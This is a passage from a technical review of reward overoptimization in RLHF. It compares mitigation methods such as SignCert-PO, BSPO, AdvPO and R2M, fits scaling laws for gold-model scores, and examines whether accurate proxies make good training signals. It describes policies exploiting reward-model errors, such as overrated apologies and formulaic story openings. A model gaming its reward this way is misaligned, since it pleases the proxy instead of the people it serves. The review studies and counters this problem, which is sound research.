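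BSPO relies on the reward model wherever its training data provide support. If the labels favour lists, the data will contain many of them, and BSPO will not stop the policy from writing more. InfoRM, a 2024 method, adds an information bottleneck to the reward model, which limits how much the model can retain about a response beyond what helps it predict the label. The bottleneck might remove incidental features, but it would keep a preference for lists because that preference helps predict such labels.

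### Robustness of the advantage sign

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents *Sign-Certified Policy Optimization* (SignCert-PO), which modifies the policy update and needs neither extra reward models nor the proxy's training data. The policy generates eight responses to each prompt, and the advantage $A_j$ of a response is its reward minus the group's average. If an error in the reward reverses the sign of an advantage, the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

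The method calculates how much the reward model's head would have to change to reverse each sign. With $h_j$ for the features of response $j$ and $\bar h$ for the group's average features, the smallest such change is $\Delta_j$, and the method multiplies the advantage by a weight $\rho_j$:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}, \qquad \rho_j = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}$$

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.6, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. The first response has fairly typical features, at a distance of 0.5 from the average. Its $\Delta$ is 1.2, its weight is 0.67, and its advantage falls to 0.4. The second is an outlier at a distance of 2. Its $\Delta$ is 0.3, its weight is −0.33, and its advantage becomes −0.2, so training makes that response less likely even though the proxy scored it above average.

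The researchers set $\varepsilon$ in each batch so that a chosen share of the responses gets a negative weight, which means that the method goes against the proxy reward on those responses. In their best setting for the smallest policy, the share is 40%.

The following table gives the gold win rates against reference responses after training. As before, Skywork 8B is the gold model for policies with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 Nano for larger ones.

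| Task and policy | Initial policy | Ordinary RL | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
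| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO comes first in five of the six rows, but its lead is large only where ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed. In the last row, it beats the untrained policy by 2.9 points, less than the standard deviation of 3.4 between its own runs. BSPO does worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on summaries with both larger policies. This may partly reflect the implementation, because the researchers found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO and wrote their own. Some of the figures for those two methods come from a single run.

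A simpler version weighted responses only by the size of their advantage and ignored how unusual their features were. It reached 54.3% with the smallest policy, so about 33 points of the 39-point gain over ordinary reinforcement learning came from giving less weight to responses that the proxy scored close to the group's average.

### A reward model that follows the policy

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, let the proxy change along with the policy. Their method, R2M, takes the policy's hidden states, the numbers in its last layer as it processes a response, and feeds them to the reward model. A small added layer picks out the relevant information and produces a second set of features, $\hat H$, alongside the reward model's own features, $H$. The reward depends on a blend of the two:

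$$H_{\text{final}} = (1-\omega)\hat H + \omega H, \qquad \omega(t) = \max\!\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos\tfrac{\pi t}{T},\; \Omega\Big)$$

In the first of $T$ training rounds, the reward model relies almost entirely on its own features. The weight on these features then falls to a floor $\Omega$ of 0.6 or 0.7. Reaching a floor of 0.6 takes about 44% of the training run.

After each round, Huang and colleagues update the added layer and the head without collecting new labels. They treat the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The loss combines the usual Bradley–Terry term with one that rewards clear separation within the group:

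$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the $p_j$ are probabilities calculated from the group's standardized rewards.

Relabelling in rounds with a gold model can correct the proxy's mistakes, but R2M has no outside source of corrections. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to overrate apologies and a policy that then exploited this error. If the most apologetic response in a group scored highest, R2M would use it as the preferred example.

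The main R2M experiments do not use a gold model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3 8B policies against an existing Skywork 8B reward model and evaluated them on public chat benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, adding R2M to a standard algorithm raised the length-corrected win rate from 21.9% to 24.8% for Qwen and from 28.4% to 34.5% for Llama. On Reddit summaries, the win rate of a Pythia 2.8B policy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

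These are gains under a judge that did not supply the training reward, but they provide less evidence about overoptimization itself. Huang and colleagues cite higher rewards and a larger KL divergence during training as signs of effective updates, but an overoptimizing policy also produces both. A curve of gold-model scores could distinguish effective updates from overoptimization.

### Who judged the policies

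The table groups the five methods by who scored the results.

| Judges | Method | Policy | Proxy | Gold model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model only | Shared encoder | OPT 1.3B | OPT 1.3B, three heads | OPT 6.7B | Gold score similar to that of a full ensemble |
| Gold model and another model | BSPO | Alpaca 7B | 774M, 1.1B, 2.7B | Llama 3 8B | Gold score kept rising; GPT-4o preferred it to the initial policy 61.5% of the time |
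| Gold model and another model | SignCert-PO | Pythia 1B, 2.8B; Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B | Same sizes as the policies | Skywork 8B or GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.0% against 21.0% for the smallest policy; 43.7% against 13.3% under Gemma 3 |
| Gold model, and people with GPT-4 | AdvPO | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | Leads over PPO of 11 points on dialogues and 57 on summaries |
| Another model only | R2M | Qwen2.5 3B; Llama 3 8B; Pythia 2.8B | Skywork 8B; Pythia 2.8B | None | Gains of 3 to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6 on summaries |

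Gemma 3 and the gold model scored the same SignCert-PO policies, so Gemma 3's scores directly test the gold scores. The outside judgments of BSPO and AdvPO evaluated new policies trained against different reward models, so they show that the methods can work in another setting, but not that the original gold scores were right.

### Simpler labels than people give

Consistent gold labels suit AdvPO particularly well because its theory assumes that a true reward exists and is close to a linear function of the proxy's features. The first assumption holds by design when a gold model supplies the labels, whereas people who disagree may not share any single reward function. The second was more plausible than usual in the AdvPO test because the proxy and gold models both came from the LLaMA family. The shared-encoder experiment had the same advantage, since all its models were OPT models.

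The independence of simulated label errors also helps some of the methods. In AdvPO's formula, the uncertainty about a kind of response falls roughly with the square root of the number of similar labelled examples, which is the right rate if each label has its own random error. But if 10,000 labels are all biased towards lists, the formula will give list-filled responses a very low uncertainty even though their reward is wrong. Ensembles have the same weakness. BSPO still had the best gold score when the researchers added 15% label noise, but that noise didn't favour any kind of response, so a policy couldn't consistently exploit it.

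SignCert-PO doesn't use the labelled data, so its confidence doesn't increase as similar labels accumulate. But it accounts only for small changes to the reward model's head. If the reward model strongly preferred lists, list-filled responses would get large advantages, and the signs of those advantages would look robust.

### Tuning and stopping with the gold score

An experimenter with a gold model can try several settings and keep the one with the best gold score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers did this for every method, using the same prompts on which they reported the results. SignCert-PO's main setting is the share of responses with a negative weight, and the win rate on summaries depends heavily on it:

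| Share with a negative weight | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 21.0% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 20.3% | 66.0% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 65.1% |
| 25% | 42.8% | 64.1% |
| 30% | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 50% | 53.4% | 53.6% |

The best share for Pythia makes the Qwen policy about seven points worse than ordinary reinforcement learning does, and the best share for Qwen gives Pythia no benefit. A developer without a gold model would need another way to choose the share, such as having people compare policies trained with different shares.

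Luck in choosing among settings is a smaller problem. Suppose all the settings of a method are equally good and their measured win rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest measured win rate will be about 3.8 points too high with six settings and about 2.5 with three. The researchers tried six shares for SignCert-PO and three thresholds for BSPO, so luck would favour SignCert-PO by about 1.3 points. Testing on fresh prompts would remove some of this luck, but a developer would still lack the gold score needed to choose a setting.

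AdvPO has a similar setting, $b$, which is the size of the region of plausible heads. BSPO depends less on tuning if its wide range of workable thresholds holds elsewhere, and taking the minimum over several heads involves no weight to tune. Constrained PPO, one of the BSPO researchers' comparison methods, uses gold scores as part of the method. They ran PPO, noted the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall, and then trained new policies to stay near that proxy score. Even so, the gold score kept changing after the proxy score had settled.

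The choice of stopping point can matter even more. SignCert-PO's 39-point lead in the Pythia 1B experiment was measured after 2,000 training steps. At their best points during training, SignCert-PO reached 62.1% and ordinary reinforcement learning reached 55.8%, a difference of about six points. Most of the 39-point lead therefore comes from avoiding a later collapse.

Developers cannot see when the gold score peaks, but they can have people compare checkpoints. At the earlier estimate of 22 cents per comparison, 500 comparisons for each of ten checkpoints would cost $1,100. These comparisons would be precise enough to avoid a fall from 56% to 21%, so a developer could recover much of the difference by stopping earlier. The same objection applies to the shared-encoder experiment, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately ran PPO for 15 epochs to bring out overoptimization. In a run that long,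 any method that slows the policy down may look better at the end.

BSPO's result under GPT-4o depends much less on when PPO stops. The final BSPO policy won 63.1% of comparisons with PPO's policy from step 158 and 60.5% with the better PPO policy from step 79.

### The gold test as a first filter

Even with these limitations, the experiments could serve as a cheap first filter. A method that fails with consistent labels and with its settings tuned on the gold score is unlikely to succeed under harder conditions. Comparisons between methods may also hold even if the absolute gains don't, since a gold model that scores one policy too high will often score the others too high as well.

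The cases with a second evaluator mostly support the first claim. In the Pythia 1B experiment, an ensemble with a variance penalty won only 6.1% of comparisons under the gold model and 3.5% under Gemma 3. The length penalty that Wang and colleagues tested also did badly under both the gold models and the outside judges. However, the filter is unfair to methods designed to correct errors in the labels. If the gold model overrates lists, a method that removes this preference will lower the gold score even if people like the responses better.

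The evidence on comparisons is more mixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives these win rates for the same policies under two judges:

| Method | Skywork, the gold model | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-penalty ensemble | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary RL | 21.0% | 13.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 25.1% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 43.7% |

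The methods rank in the same order, and SignCert-PO still leads ordinary reinforcement learning by 30 points. But the difference between AdvPO and BSPO shrinks from 6.6 points to 3.2, which is too small to be convincing given the variation between runs. The order did change for the two-proxy ensemble that Wang and colleagues tested. However, its responses were much longer than those of the policy trained without a remedy, whereas the Pythia summaries could not exceed 53 tokens. A gold model's ranking may be more reliable when the methods produce responses of similar length and style.

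Changing the policy and proxy can affect the ranking of methods more than changing the judge. On the same summarization task, with Skywork as the gold model, SignCert-PO beat BSPO by 20 points with Pythia 1B but lost by 12 with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Repeating a comparison with a second family of policies and proxies is therefore as important as adding a second judge.

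## Repeating the experiment with 32B and 70B gold models

In autumn 2026, two teams repeated the gold-model experiment with much larger gold models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to work out how much a given number of comparisons can raise the gold score. Raychev and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to test whether a more accurate proxy is also better to optimize against. Both questions matter because developers want to judge a proxy before they optimize against it.

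### A ceiling set by data and KL divergence

Gao and colleagues had found a clean rule for how the gold score changes with KL divergence, but none for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose a law that covers both. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, $K$ the KL budget, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gold rewards. Apart from constants, the largest attainable gain in gold score is

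$$\sigma\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Under light optimization, $K$ is smaller than $\log M$ and the attainable gain grows with $\sqrt{K}$. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more optimization cannot help because the labels contain too little information to guide it.

The law comes from a simplified model with a fixed set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed. For each prompt, a random share $p$ of these responses is admissible. The policy picks one admissible response after seeing the $M$ labelled pairs. Labels collected for one prompt are more useful for others when $p$ is larger.

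The limit from $K$ is the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ derived earlier. The limit from $M$ starts with a simple count, since $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses. The labels reveal nothing about any other response, so picking one of the others yields only the average reward $\mu$. The policy therefore cannot gain more than $Z$, the amount by which the best admissible response among the compared ones exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. The quantity $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those responses, where $R_i$ is the gold reward of response $i$. On average there are at most $2pM$ of them, so for every positive $t$,

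$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The left side is at least $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$, by Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the inequality behind the KL bound, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the best choice of $t$ again produces a square root. Together, the two limits are

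$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The argument never uses the accuracy of the labels, so the bound holds for both deterministic and sampled ones.

With $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.01$, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3, and the data become the tighter limit above 5.3 nats. With a million comparisons, that threshold rises to 9.9 nats and the maximum gain to 4.5, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by 37%.

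Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large $K$ and $M$, a policy can come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound. Comparing every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses takes about $M$ comparisons and, with deterministic labels, ranks them all. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the admissible responses and picks the highest-ranked. Its gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ as $K$ and $M$ grow.

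The proxy in this construction scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels, so its average score is correct however hard the policy optimizes. The gold score levels off but never falls. The theory therefore puts an upper bound on the peak gold score, but does not explain why the gold score declines with real proxies.

### Fits to the peak gold score

The experiment used Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For evaluation, the policy generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, about a third of which were on coding. Under the earlier cost assumptions, scoring these million or so responses with the gold model takes about 200 GPU hours and costs about $400.

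For each proxy, the researchers found the value of n with the highest average gold score. They then fitted $a + b f(M)$ to the peaks of ten proxies, trying four functions $f$. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation explained, for three of these fits in seven of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Optimization | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Deterministic | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
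| 0.6B | Deterministic | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6B | Sampled | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6B | Sampled | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B | Sampled | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 1.7B | Sampled | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B | Deterministic | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

In the other three settings, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explains 97–99% of the variation. Growth in proportion to $M$ fits worst everywhere.

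The plain logarithm, $\log M$, fits almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ in most rows and slightly better in the two rows that combine sampled labels with the smallest proxy. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with deterministic labels, but found no significant difference for the smallest proxy. The two functions are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape over this range. If they meet at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise in between. The data show that the peak grows very slowly with $M$, but only weakly support the square root.

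The choice between the two forms matters more for extrapolation. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the rise already seen if the square-root form holds, and 74% if the plain logarithm does.

Increasing $M$ also increased the number of prompts and training steps. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one step and the largest 500. The trend could partly reflect more varied prompts or longer training. Longer training is the less likely explanation over most of the range, since Gao and colleagues found that extra passes over the same comparisons barely helped.

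The experiment also differs from the simplified model in that each training response appears in only one pair and the evaluation uses new responses. If rewards were independent, the winner of a single pair would be only $0.56\sigma$ above average, no matter how many other pairs had labels, and there would be no gain on new responses. The real proxies improve with more data because similar responses tend to have similar rewards, which lets the proxies generalize. The theory therefore suggested which formula to try, but the evidence for the formula comes from the fits. The gold rewards were also not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail towards low scores for all four prompts that the researchers examined.

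### Selected and reweighted responses

Exponential tilting, the alternative to best-of-n in the table, approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which is also the starting point of DPO. Aouad and colleagues apply its formula to the $S = 8{,}192$ responses in the pool for each prompt. With $\hat r$ for the proxy's reward, response $y_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{S} e^{\hat r(x,y_j)/\beta}}$$

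and the gold score is the weighted average of the gold rewards. The four invented responses about the blue sky have proxy rewards of 0.3, 0.8, 1.9 and 1.0. With $\beta = 1$, response C gets a weight of 52%, and the average gold reward rises from 0.80 to 0.88 at a KL divergence of 0.18 nats. With $\beta = 0.5$, C gets 76% and the average reaches 0.94 at 0.60 nats. As $\beta$ approaches zero, C takes all the weight, as in best-of-4.

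Tilting and best-of-n gave almost identical fits, so the result does not depend on keeping only the top response. But both methods only choose among responses the initial policy has already written, and neither trains a policy. With a pool of 8,192 responses, the KL divergence under tilting cannot exceed 9.0 nats. PPO can raise the probability of responses that would almost never appear in such a pool, and proxies may fail badly on them. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

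They also recommend increasing the KL budget in step with $\log(pM)$, or by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. Their fits do not test this advice directly, because the fits describe the height of the peak rather than the KL divergence at which it occurs.

### A gold model that compares stories

Raychev and colleagues trained a gold model on preferences inferred from Reddit votes. It reads a prompt and two stories and picks the better one, without scoring either. They then had it relabel about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories and used the relabeled pairs to train proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The direct proxies were trained by supervised fine-tuning to give only a verdict. The reasoning proxies write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts.

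The team trained policies with an online form of DPO. At each step, the current policy writes two stories for every prompt, and the proxy compares them in both orders. If the verdicts cancel out, the trainer drops the pair. The trainer then updates the policy on the remaining pairs using the DPO loss. The proxy therefore labels whatever the policy has learned to write, including stories that exploit the proxy's mistakes.

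Without gold scores, the researchers needed another way to draw the curves. They sampled stories from the policy every ten training steps, had the gold model compare stories from different stages and runs, and fitted Elo ratings to the results. Elo ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 rating points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The researchers fitted a separate set of ratings to the proxy's comparisons. The proxy and gold ratings have no common scale, so they can show that the two trends differ but not how large the proxy–gold gap is.

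Overoptimization is still visible. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained against a reasoning proxy of the same size, its proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

### More accurate proxies, weaker policies

In seven of eight settings, the policy trained with the direct proxy reached the higher peak gold rating, even though the reasoning proxies were more accurate at every size. The table gives the direct proxy's lead at the peak, with a 95% interval, and the win rate that this lead implies.

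| Policy | Proxy | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the stored comparisons but not from retraining, and each policy comes from a single run. Policies trained with the direct proxies also declined less late in training, losing an average of 60 points between the peak and the end of the run, compared with 130 for those trained with the reasoning proxies.

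The same mismatch appeared within one training run. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 matched 79.2% of the gold labels and the one from step 300 matched 82.3%, but the earlier version produced the better policy.

One possible reason is that accuracy counts mistakes without regard to their effect. For a given pair, let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log ratio of the story that the gold model prefers minus that of the other story. Giving the pair the wrong label changes the gradient of the DPO loss by

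$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$$

This change varies from pair to pair. A proxy whose few mistakes all push the policy in one direction can do more harm than one with many scattered mistakes. The researchers did not keep the data needed to test this explanation.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning and direct proxies were trained with different methods. All the models are from the Qwen3 family, so they may share errors. The direct proxies may share more errors with the gold model than the reasoning proxies do, because the gold model also gives direct verdicts and was trained by supervised fine-tuning. Part of the direct proxies' advantage could therefore come from matching the gold model's mistakes.

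Policy size mattered more here than in the 2022 experiment. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold rating around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. Larger policies may exploit a proxy's weaknesses sooner. But Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, and a larger policy might move further with each step, so the results need not conflict.

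### What another judge made of the stories

The gold model's 79% agreement with Reddit votes was measured only on stories written by people. To check its judgments of the policies' stories, Raychev and colleagues had a much larger, 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare the best policies from the two kinds of proxy. For 4-billion-parameter policies, the larger model chose the story from the direct proxy's policy in 17 of 40 comparisons when the proxies had 4 billion parameters and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

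The total of 42 out of 80, or 52.5%, has a 95% interval of 42–63%. The researchers rightly call this inconclusive about which kind of proxy is better, but it is more informative about the size of the advantage. The gold ratings imply win rates of 69% and 82% in these two settings, or about 60 wins out of 80. An error-prone judge would pull the win rate towards 50%, so the gap does not prove the gold model wrong, but it does suggest that the direct proxies' lead is smaller than the gold ratings indicate or depends on that particular gold model.

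The stories give another reason for doubt. When both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct proxy's best policy opened with the same line. The gold model cannot penalize this repetition, just as the expert model that graded stories one at a time could not. People reading one story each might not mind it, but anyone reading several would notice.

### Earlier tests of proxy accuracy

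Other researchers had already found that accuracy on fixed pairs is an unreliable guide to a proxy's value in optimization. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. Each model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how much of the attainable gain the proxy delivered:

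$$\frac{\text{gain in gold score from optimizing the proxy}}{\text{gain in gold score from optimizing the gold model directly}}$$

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict the ratio, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different gains.

If a proxy's only error were independent, normally distributed noise, this could not happen. Wen and colleagues express the relationship between accuracy and the retained share of a proxy gain as an integral that they solve numerically. It simplifies to

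$$\text{retained share} = \cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. A proxy with 75% accuracy would keep half of its gain in gold terms, and one with 90% accuracy would keep 90%. The measured results included clear outliers. With the model trained on unflipped labels as gold, the gold score hardly fell under any proxy. With a model trained on 15% flipped labels as gold, it declined under nearly all of them, at similar accuracy. The proxies must have had other kinds of error, which accuracy did not capture.

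A better-designed test can predict much more. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 existing reward models on mathematics problems, where they could replace the gold score with the correctness of the answer. They fitted the 2022 best-of-n formula to the true and proxy curves, $f$ and $g$, and summarized overoptimization in one number:

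$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^k f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ its largest value. If the true curve is $d(1 - 0.2d)$, the proxy curve is $d$, and $k$ is 2.5, then $\gamma$ is 0.5. Measuring $\gamma$ for a single reward model took more than 500,000 model calls, so the researchers looked for a test that would predict $\gamma$ with fewer calls. They tried 16 designs, each checking whether a reward model scores correct solutions above wrong ones. The table gives the $r^2$ between the test results and $\gamma$ for four of them.

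| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Mistral policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first design, from a popular public benchmark, predicts almost nothing. People's solutions averaged 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's rewritten versions averaged 407. The wrong solutions in the benchmark were also long, so a reward model could pass or fail on length alone. The other designs compare solutions of more similar length, and the last two also require a reward model to get several comparisons right at once. However, the design that best predicted $\gamma$ did not best predict the results of PPO. One design with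 an $r^2$ of about 0.9 for $\gamma$ reached only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83.

Raychev and colleagues measured accuracy on single pairs of stories written by people, much like the weaker designs, but the proxies later had to judge stories written by a policy. A test on several stories per prompt from various models might have favoured the direct proxies from the start. Testing only on the policy's own stories might not be enough, because Wen and colleagues found that test responses from the model being optimized did not consistently improve the prediction.

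Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a proxy scores good and bad responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a perfectly accurate proxy with a reward variance of 0.11 by compressing the differences between a gold model's rewards without changing their order. Another proxy was right on only 66% of pairs from the initial policy but had a variance of 0.63, and it raised the gold score faster. They prove that training time must grow at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. This effect cannot explain the results with stories, because online DPO uses only which response the proxy prefers, not by how much.

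The optimization method also matters. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model works for best-of-n, but that results in RLHF training also depend on whether the policy and reward model share a lineage. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, 2025) describes a test without a gold model. It compared 12 measures of reward-model quality with human preferences, collected on a large crowdsourcing platform, for policies produced by full RLHF training.
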